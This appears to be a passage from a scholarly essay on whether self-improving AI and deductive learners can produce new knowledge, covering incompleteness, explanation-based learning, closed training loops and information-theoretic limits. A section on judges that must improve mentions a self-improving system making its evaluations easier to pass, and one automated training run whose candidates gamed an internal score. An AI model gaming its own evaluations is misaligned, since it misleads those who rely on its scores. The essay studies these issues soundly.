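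Gödel made a similar point in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. He asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A machine can try every string of n symbols, but with n = 1,000 and only two symbols to choose from, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Gödel wrote that if the time needed grew only in proportion to n or n², machines could entirely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms, and that this would have "consequences of the greatest magnitude". A fast machine would have the same axioms and closure as a slow one, so these consequences would come entirely from speed. Most complexity theorists believe that no method this fast exists for all statements, but nobody has proved it.

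Aaronson acknowledges a weakness in arguments based only on how running time grows. The ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, so by the usual definitions, solving chess takes constant time, even if the constant is 10⁶⁰ steps. The argument is stronger when it uses actual computing budgets. With 30 choices at each step, a computer 1,000 times faster can search proofs only two steps longer in the same time. If every one of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tested a billion sequences per second since the Big Bang, together they could have tried every sequence of 72 steps, but less than a hundred-billionth of the sequences of 80 steps. The program described earlier, which picks the right step nine times in ten, needs only a few thousand attempts to find an 80-step proof.

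## The view that novelty must come from outside the system

A good search guide can make an 80-step proof easy to find, but it doesn't supply the axioms, choose the theorem or check the result. People who think novelty must come from outside the system regard such contributions as the real source of anything new.

The best-known statement of this view is in Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She added that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and that its purpose was to help in "making available what we are already acquainted with".

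Lovelace accepted that the engine could find results nobody knew, but thought that people had to decide which ones were worth finding. In Note F she pointed out that it could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, and expected it to find values too laborious for people to calculate. She also considered giving it arbitrary formulas, which might produce numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, but doubted that this would be more than "a kind of philosophical amusement".

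Turing's remark that machines often surprised him leaves part of the objection unanswered. Delacroix (2021), in *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, argues that surprising someone is different from originating something. A pupil who has mastered long division has operational autonomy, but originality requires creative autonomy, the ability to reinterpret what others expect. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that no expert had anticipated and that made experts reconsider their understanding of the game. Delacroix calls the move generative but not original, because it was one of the many moves the rules allow. By that standard, no human move in Go can be original either. The argument is stronger where people can change the rules or the aim.

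### Facts, concepts and problems

Outside input is anything a loop uses but did not produce. It may be facts about the world, axioms, concepts, problems or a verifier. The case that a loop needs outside input is much stronger for some of these than for others.

This view is strongest for empirical facts. Nobody can deduce the population of Norway from the axioms of arithmetic. A system can get better at analysing the observations it has, but by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, analysis can't add information about whatever produced them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural guess for the next number is 10, but infinitely many programs print the same four numbers and then continue differently, and only further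 observations can rule them out.

The case for novelty having to come from outside is much weaker for concepts, at least in principle. Definitions add no theorems, and a system could find any definition by trying every combination of the terms it has. In practice that search may be infeasible, and the provers that Benzmüller and colleagues tested needed people to supply definitions.

Choosing a problem is partly a question of value. A program that lists the theorems of arithmetic will eventually reach all of them, but almost none will interest anybody, and nothing in the axioms distinguishes the few that will. In a footnote to *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing said he was leaving out "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others". But a person can supply a problem in one sentence, and some programs now generate their own. A system's need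 for problems is therefore better evidence about who directs its work than about what it can discover.

### What incompleteness implies about axioms

Gödel's incompleteness theorems support the outside view for axioms. He proved in 1931 that if a system is consistent (it never proves a contradiction), includes Peano's axioms, and has axioms that a program can list in full, then it cannot prove some true statements of arithmetic. His second theorem identifies one of them, the statement that the system is consistent. These truths lie outside the system's deductive closure, so better search cannot reach them.

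The theorem applies to one fixed list of axioms, and a program can easily extend its list by adding the statement that its present axioms are consistent. If the old axioms were true, the new one is too, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) note in *Feferman's completeness theorem* that the enlarged system is then stronger. A mathematician who reasons from a stated list of axioms faces the same limit as a program, so the theorem doesn't give people an advantage. It also doesn't show that any particular unsolved problem is out of reach, and most problems may be open only because nobody has found the proof.

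Turing asked how far a system could get by adding axioms repeatedly. In the modern version of his construction, T(0) consists of Peano's axioms. Each later system adds a reflection principle for every statement φ of arithmetic:

if T(n) proves φ, then φ

The case where φ is 0 = 1 shows why this makes the system stronger. Since 0 is not 1, the new axiom implies that T(n) doesn't prove 0 = 1, so T(n + 1) proves that T(n) is consistent. The process can continue past all the finite stages. T(ω) combines the axioms of T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, and T(ω + 1) adds the reflection principles for T(ω). The labels ω and ω + 1 are ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

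Turing then considered statements of the form "every number has property P", where a program can check whether any given number has P. Fermat's last theorem can be put in this form. He proved that for any true statement of this form, the stages can be described so that T(ω + 1) proves it.

The proof depends on how a program lists the axioms of T(ω), which requires a description of the finite stages. Turing's description checks the numbers in order. As long as each number has the property, the description specifies the ordinary next stage. If a number lacks it, the description specifies a stage that is its own successor. The axioms of such a stage would assert their own consistency, and by Gödel's argument they would be contradictory. The system can prove that a single exception would therefore make T(ω) inconsistent. T(ω + 1) can also prove that T(ω) is consistent, so it can prove that there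 are no exceptions.

But the description numbers the stages correctly only if the statement is true, so anyone who accepted the description as a genuine ordinal would already be assuming the result. Turing called his completeness theorem "of no value" for this reason.

Turing conjectured that the method would reach every truth of arithmetic, including statements that a program can't check one number at a time. In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman showed that it doesn't, but that a stronger reflection principle does:

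for every number x, if T proves that x has a property, then x has it

With this principle, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage of some sequence. Pakhomov and colleagues calculated the length needed. A sequence of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough for a true statement that starts with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating groups of "for every" and "there is". That length depends only on the form of the statement, so the information about which statements of that form are true has to come from the particular way of describing the sequence.

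Some single paths through the ordinals reach every arithmetical truth, but according to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths themselves. Feferman (1998) wrote in *Ordinal logics* that the method becomes problematic for its intended use without a clear rationale for choosing the description of an ordinal. Later work added a "boot-strap" condition, which lets a system use a description only after recognising that it describes an ordinal. A program can follow this rule unaided if recognising this means proving it. But then a single program can list every theorem the process produces, so Gödel's theorem applies to the process as a whole.

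Turing thought that mathematicians use both ingenuity and intuition. They use ingenuity to find useful arrangements of steps, which a machine could replace by searching through every proof. They use intuition to make judgments without conscious reasoning, such as the judgment that a description picks out an ordinal, and no formal system can entirely eliminate the need for it. But Turing described intuitive judgments as "often but by no means invariably correct". A program could also guess at new axioms, but its conclusions would then no longer be guaranteed to be true, as with the inductive learners that Dietterich studied.

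### Loops in which a model judges itself

Even a system with all the facts and axioms it needs must be able to tell whether a change is an improvement. Zenil and colleagues argue that a closed loop can't do this. They call a loop closed to the extent that its training targets, judges and evidence all come from one family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. This definition doesn't depend on human involvement, so a system that ran its own experiments could work alone for years without being closed.

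Suppose that a language model generates text and its successor trains to predict that text. If Q is the first model's probability distribution over texts and R is the successor's, the successor's average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the text is, and the successor can't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so a perfectly trained successor is a copy of the original.

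Training a model on a finite sample of its own output can reduce its diversity. In the simplest case, each generation reproduces the output frequencies in N samples from the previous one. Rare outputs disappear by chance and cannot return. If diversity is the probability that two random outputs differ, it falls on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N per generation. With 1,000 samples each time, about 37% of the original diversity remains after 1,000 generations. This illustrates one cause of model collapse, but it isn't a forecast for real systems, because neural networks do more than copy frequencies.

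A little outside data can be enough to correct a model's errors, even if its share shrinks toward zero over the generations. Zenil and colleagues originally required this share to stay above some minimum, but they withdrew the condition because the cumulative effect is what matters in their model. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and the original error disappears. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and half of the original error remains forever.

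The outside signal can be a check on the system's output rather than data. A chess program can generate every game it trains on, but its training loop is still open to an outside signal because the rules of chess determine who won. Similarly, a proof checker can reject an invalid proof regardless of how much confidence the model assigns to it.

Zenil and colleagues also ran an experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. A program was given the first eight digits, selected a rule that fitted them and then went through 14 rounds of updates. In the closed version, it added its own predictions to its evidence. By the end, it predicted 54% of the next 64 digits correctly, little better than chance, and identified only one of the 48 rules. When each round instead revealed a true digit from a random position, the program predicted 99% correctly and identified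 42 rules. In both versions, the selected rule always fitted the accepted evidence perfectly, so checking that fit could not show which program was learning.

The closed version had almost no chance of succeeding, because a rule can't contradict its own predictions. The open version also received more help than a verifier gives. A proof checker only accepts or rejects what a model proposes, while this program received true digits it hadn't worked out. The experiment therefore supports the need for facts more than the need for a verifier.

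### When the judge also has to improve

The goal of chess stays the same however strong a player becomes. But the idea of an intelligence explosion usually involves a system that improves across many subjects and also improves its methods of evaluation. Such a system might just make its evaluations easier to pass. Zenil and colleagues regard this as the hard case for self-improvement. They think a system can revise its methods of evaluation as long as each revision faces some test that the system isn't rewriting at the same time. They don't claim to have proved that a neural network can't improve itself without such a test.

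Using a different model as the judge may not provide much independence. Zenil and colleagues compared how 26 versions of language models predicted simple digit sequences. The part of the predictions that no mixture of simple rules could explain had a correlation of 0.47 within model families and 0.29 across them. The comparison is exploratory, and the measurement method may have produced some of the correlation.

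At least one self-improving system has detected a flaw in the measure it used to evaluate its own progress. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes A-Evolve-Training, which spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter language model without human involvement. Candidate models began to reach record scores on the system's internal measure without doing any better on an external one. The system then treated a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. It had an external score for comparison, which a fully closed loop would lack.

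### What the sceptical results leave open

In a July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues take a sceptical position on self-improving AI. They argue, among other things, that models degrade when they train themselves without an outside signal. Their support for this includes the older, stronger version of Zenil's argument and the *Mirror Loop* study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change fell by 55%, and the revisions mostly reworded what was already there. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restart progress.

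Sceptics also argue that computing and physical limits may prevent runaway growth even with an outside signal. The evidence is divided. Whitfill and Wu analysed data from four AI companies in two ways. In one analysis, research labour could substitute for computing power, which would allow software alone to speed up progress. In the other, progress needed both labour and computing power.

The remaining argument is that AI systems lack the judgment to choose good research problems. On the SoundnessBench test, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and tended to rate them too highly. Chen and colleagues add that someone must also decide which questions to consider and notice when a question is no longer worth asking. A verifier can't help with this, because it only checks answers to a question it has been given.

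They write that none of these results limits what AI can achieve by improving at fixed tasks while people set the direction, which they think is arguably how leading companies already work. They accept that purely closed loops degrade, but point out that no practical system has to be purely closed. Nobody has established how little outside input is enough to prevent this.

For some tasks, a fixed verifier may be only a few kilobytes. People who think search cost is the real limit can therefore reply that anyone who counts such a verifier as outside input has conceded most of the dispute. Somebody supplies the rules of chess once, and they contain no advice about openings or endgames. If a program can start from those rules and become stronger than any human player, it has worked out everything else by computing. The outside view is then compatible with enormous self-improvement at any task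 that has a compact verifier.

Every answer the program gets by consulting the rules already follows from them, and the program can store a copy of the rules and work out the answers itself. Millions of consultations therefore add no information to the few kilobytes of rules, though a defender of the outside view might count them as further input. Whether the verifier is inside or outside then depends on where an observer draws the boundary, as it did for Dietterich's grandmaster. It matters more that training can't change the verifier, so the program can't raise its score by altering the rules.

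This reply doesn't work for questions that no short list of rules can settle. Whether a new drug is safe depends on facts that somebody has to observe. Zenil and colleagues point out that in an unfamiliar area of science, a researcher may also have to decide what to measure and which instruments to build before testing a theory.

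## What stopped deductive learners in practice

The symbolic learners of the 1980s and 1990s rarely came close to exhausting their deductive closure. On subjects with complete starting rules, such as chess and simple planning puzzles, they ran out of computing time first. On most practical subjects, the rules were incomplete or wrong, and more computing time could not have corrected them.

### Proofs too long to build

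EBL needs a proof before it can learn anything. To learn which opening moves in chess are sound, a program would first have to prove that some opening move guarantees White at least a draw, which no computer has managed. Mitchell and colleagues called this the intractable theory problem. The problem is less severe near the end of a game, where proofs are short. They describe a program Steven Minton wrote in 1984 that learned from wins in Go-Moku, where players try to get five pieces in a row. The program worked back from a finished row through the moves that had produced it and found that a player can force a win from three in a row with one blank space on one side and two on the other.

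Even a simple question can be intractable if the theory is too detailed. Quantum physics covers stacking a box on a table, but nobody could build the proof. People get round such problems with simpler, approximate theories. A chess player might assume, for example, that a king is safe with many friendly pieces around it. Mitchell and colleagues thought that a program could learn from explanations based on such assumptions, but left open how it would construct them and decide when to trust them. The assumption about the king doesn't follow from the rules of chess, because a knight can checkmate a king hemmed in by its own pieces. A program that relied on it would lose EBL's guarantee but could finish its proofs.

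### When learned rules cost more than they save

Even when proofs are easy to find, storing the results may not pay. At each decision, the program has to check which of its stored rules apply, and this takes time even if none do. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, point out that the total benefit of using such knowledge must exceed the total cost of these checks. For a single rule, the average gain per decision is

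utility = (savings per use × frequency of use) − cost of checking

where the frequency is the share of decisions to which the rule applies. If too many rules have negative utility, the program gets slower as it learns. Researchers call this the utility problem.

Suppose that a program takes 300 milliseconds per decision and then learns 50 rules. Each rule takes 5 milliseconds to check and saves 200 milliseconds when it applies, and no two rules apply to the same decision. Ten of the rules apply to 8% of decisions each, so each has a utility of 0.08 × 200 − 5 = 11 milliseconds. The other forty apply to only 0.5% of decisions each, so each has a utility of 0.005 × 200 − 5 = −4 milliseconds. With all 50 rules, the average decision takes

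300 − (10 × 11) + (40 × 4) = 350 milliseconds

Learning has made the program slower. If it deletes the forty rare rules, the average falls to 190 milliseconds.

### Minton's experiments with PRODIGY

Minton tested this remedy in PRODIGY, a program that plans actions to reach a goal. PRODIGY used EBL to learn control rules, which guide choices such as which goal to pursue next and which action to try. It learned from failures as well as successes. When it could prove that a choice led to a dead end, it stored a rule for rejecting that choice in similar situations. As it solved more problems, it estimated each rule's utility and deleted the rules that took more time to check than they saved.

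Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's book on PRODIGY describes experiments in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop, with several hundred randomly generated problems in all. In each domain, PRODIGY learned rules from selected training problems, evaluated them, and then attempted test problems of increasing complexity. It kept only about 20% of the rules it had generated. With those rules it ran two to three times faster than without learning, which was close to its speed with hand-written rules.

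Zito-Wolf had expected the benefit of a good control rule to multiply as problems get longer, because the rule removes options at every choice. Minton's data did not clearly show this. Zito-Wolf could not tell whether the cause was PRODIGY, the tests or the way the book presented the results, and suggested trying harder puzzles.

One explanation is that EBL suits only some kinds of problem. Etzioni (1990) argues in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that PRODIGY depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't apply the same reasoning repeatedly. A proof that a robot can reach one room through a second, and the second through a third, is recursive. A rule learned from a route through three rooms may not cover a route through four. Etzioni also built STATIC, which derived control rules by analysing the problem definitions in advance instead of learning from examples. It matched PRODIGY in all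 of Minton's domains, so the training problems had supplied little that the definitions lacked.

Later work found further faults in the rules themselves. In *Why EBL Produces Overly-Specific Knowledge*, Etzioni and Minton report that EBL often makes its rules too narrow by keeping irrelevant features of its training examples. *COMPOSER*, a paper on a learning system of the same name, criticises PRODIGY's method of estimating utility, partly for relying on a single example. A rule's value also depends on which other rules the planner already has, so the COMPOSER system adopts a rule only if, with high probability, the rule will improve the current planner.

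### Expensive chunks in Soar

A single learned rule can take more computation than the reasoning it replaces. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared Soar's performance on eight tasks before and after chunking. An overall speedup below 1 means Soar was slower after chunking.

| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Overall speedup |
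|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 10.3 |
| Water jug | 9.1 times | 5.2 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 11.1 times | 5.0 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.5 times | 0.85 |
| 2-Queens | 5.2 times | 0.32 |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 0.25 |

After learning, Soar needed far fewer actions on every task, but four tasks took longer. On the magic square, it learned only five chunks, yet each action then took about 25 times as long and the whole task four times as long.

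Checking whether a learned rule, or chunk, applied took too much work. Suppose Soar learns a rule for finding a three-step path on a grid. Its conditions might be that the starting point connects to a second point, the second to a third and the third to the goal. If each point has four neighbours, there are 4³ = 64 routes to check. For a ten-step path there are more than a million. Soar may have found the original path quickly because a control rule steered it in the right direction, but ordinary chunking omits such rules because the proof that the path exists doesn't need them. Checking the chunk then requires the search that the control rule had avoided. This kind of matching is NP-hard in the worst case, so it has no fast general method unless P equals NP.

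Tambe and colleagues found these four tasks among several dozen that researchers had tried in Soar, so expensive chunks were uncommon. To avoid them, they restricted the language in which Soar's rules are written, so that the time to check a rule grows at most in proportion to its length. However, a task may then need many more rules, each covering fewer cases.

### Keeping the cost of a rule within bounds

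In *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, Kim and Rosenbloom regard computationally demanding rules as an avoidable defect in the learning method. They trace the extra computation in Soar to three kinds of information that learning discarded. The first was the control knowledge that had guided the original search. The second was which partial results were equivalent, so Soar processed them separately. The third was the branching structure of the proof, which learning flattened into a single list of conditions. The flattened rule was still correct, but it could force Soar to combine results from unrelated branches too early.

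Kim and Rosenbloom changed the method to keep all three kinds of information, and proved that using a learned rule would then take no more computation than the problem solving it replaced. In a 1996 experiment, they tested the effect of keeping the proof's structure. On twelve grid problems, Soar took an average of 0.46 seconds without learning, 1.42 with flattened rules and 0.34 with structured ones. On the magic square, the flattened version produced over eight million partial matches and ran out of memory on the first of nine subproblems. Structured rules reduced the average time per subproblem from 4.51 seconds to 0.50.

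Engineers also made progress on the slowdown caused by storing many rules. Kim and Rosenbloom cite work by the computer scientist Robert Doorenbos, in which a system learned more than a million rules while the time needed to match them grew more slowly than their number. The slowdowns in Soar were therefore largely an engineering problem, not a limit on what deduction can achieve.

The guarantee is narrow, however. It compares a rule with the problem solving that produced it, so it cannot help if the program never solves the problem, and it does not resolve the intractable theory problem. It also does not ensure that the stored solution is good. Tambe and Rosenbloom's *On the Masking Effect* describes how a program with a learned rule may accept the rule's solution and miss a better one that its original methods would have found.

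### Learning forks and skewers in chess

*A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) describes Wyl2, a program that combined proofs with guesses. It learned chess concepts such as the knight fork, in which a knight attacks the king and another piece at once, then takes the other piece when the king moves away. In a skewer, a piece checks the king and then captures a piece that was behind it. Both are special cases of a broader concept, a check that leads to the loss of material. A program can prove that a position fits this broader concept by looking only two moves ahead, one for each player, so intractability wasn't an obstacle.

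Ordinary EBL still failed to learn the special cases. It generalises an example as far as the proof allows, and the rules of chess don't require the piece that gives check to be the one that captures. When given a knight fork, it therefore dropped this condition and learned a concept that was too broad. It correctly learned only one of the five concepts in the test, the general concept that covers the special cases.

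Wyl2 used a method called induction over explanations. It proved that each of several examples was a case of the broad concept, then looked for features the proofs shared. If the same piece gave check and made the capture every time, Wyl2 added that as a condition. It learned all five concepts correctly with either of two versions of the rules of chess, one of them written for another purpose.

The risk is that a few examples may share a feature by accident. Suppose that an irrelevant feature has d equally likely values. The chance that it has the same value in all of m independent examples is

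(1/d)ᵐ⁻¹

If there are ten such features with eight values each, five examples give a better than 99% chance of ruling out every accidental match. With two values each, it takes eleven. Learning is slower when some values are more common than others. Only about one in ten of the possible king forks involved a knight, so Wyl2 often saw many examples before learning that the general concept included both knights and other pieces.

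Wyl2 needed eight examples to define the knight fork exactly in 99% of trials, and 38 for the hardest concept. Flann and Dietterich report that ID3, which had no chess theory, needed 3,327 examples to reach 90% accuracy on the knight fork. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is so large that Wyl2's domain theory must explain much of it. Flann and Dietterich do not claim that Wyl2 played better chess as a result.

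Wyl2's success gives some support to the outside view, because the teacher's choice of examples, not the rules of chess, singled out the knight fork as a concept worth having.

Flann and Dietterich also argued that some supposedly deductive learners had been guessing. After LEX2 integrated 5x² by moving the 5 outside the integral, it stored a rule that this was the best first step for similar problems. The rule is wrong for 0x⁴, where it is better to multiply by the zero. LEX2 had proved that the step led to a solution, but had only assumed that it was the best step. Flann and Dietterich thought that PRODIGY's preference rules relied on the same kind of assumption, but Zito-Wolf held that PRODIGY could justify all its control knowledge from its theories of the domain and the problem solver.

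### Theories that were incomplete or wrong

Mitchell and colleagues recognised that chess was unusual. For most real-world learning tasks, they thought it unrealistic to expect a theory strong enough to prove that an example belongs to the concept. No available economic theory, for example, could prove why a particular share had doubled in price over a year. A weak theory could still suggest which features to examine, such as the company's cash reserves, and which to ignore, such as its president's middle initial.

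An incorrect theory causes a different kind of failure, in which the program can prove a false conclusion. The program that learned about stacking assumed that every end table weighs 5. Its definition of safety allowed only lighter objects on top of fragile ones, but its rule would approve placing a box that weighs 4 on a fragile end table that actually weighs 2. Correcting the rule would require weighing the table, since a faster search would only produce the same mistake sooner.

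Some researchers responded by starting from data. UNIMEM, a program by Michael Lebowitz, searched the voting records of members of the US Congress for patterns, such as midwesterners voting for farm subsidies. It then tried to explain each pattern from its domain theory, and could use the explanations to refine the pattern or reject it as a coincidence. Searching the data first gave the program patterns that the theory might not have produced.

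The experiments with PRODIGY and Soar support the search-cost view, since both systems had trouble with conclusions that their rules already implied. But researchers had chosen domains they could describe completely, where missing facts were unlikely to be the obstacle, so the results can't establish which limit matters more in general. Zito-Wolf considered the demand for a complete and correct theory "untenable" in many domains, including most dealings with the world at large.

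A program may resort to guessing when its theory is intractable, as in chess, or incomplete, as with share prices. It can test a guess about chess by playing more games, but it needs data from the market to test a guess about share prices.

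## Whether computation alone can create information

The slowdowns in PRODIGY and Soar were faults of particular programs, and engineers corrected many of them. A version of the ceiling argument from information theory applies to every program, including neural networks that train on their own output. If no computation can create information, then a system that only processes the information it already has can't gain any.

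### Two inequalities

In Shannon's theory, the entropy of an uncertain quantity is the average number of bits needed to report its value. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a foregone conclusion has none. The mutual information I(X;W) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about W. Suppose that W is some fact about the world, X is the data somebody has collected about it, and Y is whatever a program computes from X alone. The data processing inequality is

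I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

The result of a computation can't carry more information about the world than the data that went into it. If a photograph of a number plate is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 look identical, no software can recover the digit from that photograph. Sharpening may make the other digits easier to read, but the information about them was already in the photograph.

A second theory measures individual strings of symbols. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have very low complexity, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits. For any computable function f,

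K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and c is a small constant. The proof is simple. One way to print f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and pass the result to the shortest program for f, and c covers the code that joins them.

If a program derives theorems from a list of axioms, the first N theorems it prints have little more Kolmogorov complexity than the axioms, the program and the number N combined. By this measure, a library of a million theorems derived from a page of axioms contains hardly more information than the axioms and the program.

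### Mahoney's bound on self-improving programs

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports a similar result by Matt Mahoney about programs that write their own successors. Mahoney defines a goal as a function that scores a program's output, and one program improves on another if it scores higher in the same running time. He proved that in an endless sequence of programs, where each writes a better one, the complexity of the nth program grows at most in proportion to log n.

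The reason is that anyone who has P₁ and the number n can reproduce Pₙ by running P₁, then running the program it writes, and continuing until the nth version appears. Therefore

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + K(n) + c

Writing down the number of generations, n, takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A million generations of improvement therefore add about 20 bits, and a billion add about 30. Yampolskiy concludes from this that a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

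That conclusion doesn't follow, because complexity is a poor measure of knowledge or ability. Suppose the goal is to print the largest possible number, and version n of a program multiplies its input by n. Each version can write the next by adding one to its multiplier. This sequence appears to satisfy Mahoney's definition, and its complexity grows about as fast as the bound allows, but nobody would say the program is becoming more intelligent. As the essay *Complexity and Intelligence* points out, random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity.

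The bound also leaves out running time. Reproducing the billionth version from the first requires repeating the work of all the generations in between. A comment in an online debate about this argument, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, notes that a machine can only build machines it could simulate, but that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation.

Yampolskiy also offers an informal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve some problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if "can solve" means "can solve given unlimited time". There is no contradiction if the original program can't solve the problem within an hour and its successor can.

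Mahoney's bound implies that if a program receives no outside input after it starts, everything in its later versions must come from the first version and the number of generations. If the program can make observations, Pₙ also depends on those observations, and the bound no longer applies.

### Closed training loops

Researchers have recently applied the data processing inequality to language models that train on their own output. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, let X stand for whatever determines which answers are correct and Zₜ for the state of the model after t rounds. If the model generates all its own training data and no other part of the process depends on X, then

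I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ)

The model's information about the task can fall but can't rise. Random sampling doesn't change this, because it gives the model more varied answers to train on but no information about which ones are right.

Li and colleagues illustrate the decline with a model they trained to judge whether responses followed a user's instructions. In one version, the judge had to infer the criteria itself and then trained on its own earlier judgments. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer in each round until it rejected nearly all of them, even though each critique looked reasonable by itself.

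They exempt loops that use an outside signal S, such as a proof checker, a test suite or a judge that doesn't change as the model trains. The inequality then becomes

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ)

The last term is the information the signal carries about the task beyond what the model already has. It limits how much the model could gain in a round but doesn't guarantee any gain. The signal can be imprecise, but if it drifts along with the model, the term shrinks toward zero.

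Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, prove the same inequality for closed loops and make the same exception for outside data and checks against true answers. They also tested R-Zero, a method in which one model writes questions and another answers them. Over 15 rounds of training on mathematics, accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

The experiment supports the theorem less than it first appears to. If the loop was closed, accuracy rose for several rounds without new information about the task, so a model can improve by making better use of the information it already has. But according to an appendix, this run compared answers with the correct ones. In that case the loop was open, and the inequality doesn't explain why accuracy later fell.

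### Theorems and facts

The inequality sets no limit when the question is whether a theorem follows from given axioms, because the axioms allow only one answer and its entropy is therefore zero. In Shannon's terms, this is the problem Hintikka called the scandal of deduction.

Suppose X is the complete list of theorems that follow from the standard axioms of mathematics. A model that can prove every theorem in a textbook and a model that can prove none of them both have zero mutual information with X. If training turns the second model into the first, the inequality for closed loops becomes 0 ≤ 0, which does not rule out the improvement or measure the work required. Zenil and colleagues, although sceptical of closed loops, similarly accept that the conservation of information sets an upper limit but does not determine which method to use.

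The same reasoning conflicts with the exemption. Consulting the proof checker Lean, like consulting the rules of chess, adds no information for a model that already has the rules, so strictly I(X;S|Zₜ) is also zero. Li and colleagues count proof checkers among the signals that supply information. This is sensible in practice, because a model can't predict every verdict without doing the check, but a definition of information that assumes unlimited computing doesn't capture that benefit.

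For contingent facts, the inequality does set a limit. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. A learner sees that the function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves, and has to predict where it maps 0. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, about 288 quintillion, and they are split evenly among the 19 possible answers.

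More than one function fits the three observations. Most people would guess the function that leaves every number unchanged, which gives 0 for 0. The remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits, but gives 9 for 0. Experience with earlier problems doesn't settle which is right, because assuming that new problems will resemble old ones is a guess of the same kind. Every learner that does better than chance therefore starts out preferring some hypotheses to others, and that preference doesn't come from its data.

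Ebtekar and colleagues recommend preferring programs that can be specified briefly using information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can outperform this ideal method only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data. No algorithm can generate that information. The ideal method isn't computable, so the theorem limits what even unlimited computing could achieve. For questions about the world, this limit is much stronger than Mahoney's bound.

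Computation within this limit can still be very useful. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unseen planet, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. The calculation added no information to the observations of Uranus, but without it the observers wouldn't have known where to look.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives a result in which the gap between having information and being able to use it is as wide as possible. Suppose X is a random string of n bits, and it is scrambled with a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Every scrambled string corresponds to exactly one original, so the two contain the same n bits of information. The task is to say whether a randomly chosen set of positions in X contains an odd number of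 ones. This is easy to count from X, but no polynomial-time method can do meaningfully better than guessing when given only the scrambled string and the chosen positions.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes this difference into account. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible data and runs within a time limit T. One can describe a dataset X in two parts, first the program, which takes |P| bits, and then the data encoded with the help of the program's probabilities. A better program makes the second part shorter but may itself be longer. Let P* be the program that minimises the average total,

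|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E stands for the average over possible datasets. The two parts of this shortest description give the two measures:

epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with a given time limit can learn from the data, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives every outcome the same probability. A string of alternating zeros and ones is low in both.

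The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* applies the idea to mathematics. A very short program can describe every theorem Lean accepts by generating all possible strings and checking each one. With unlimited time, nobody would need a longer description. With a time limit, a better program would probably have to store the patterns that recur most often in proofs, so the epiplexity would be higher.

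Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with limited time, computation can create information. Their proof uses pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no fast program can reliably distinguish from coin tosses. Theorem 12 states that if a generator G turns k bits into n bits, then

H(G(seed)) − H(seed) > n − k − nε − c

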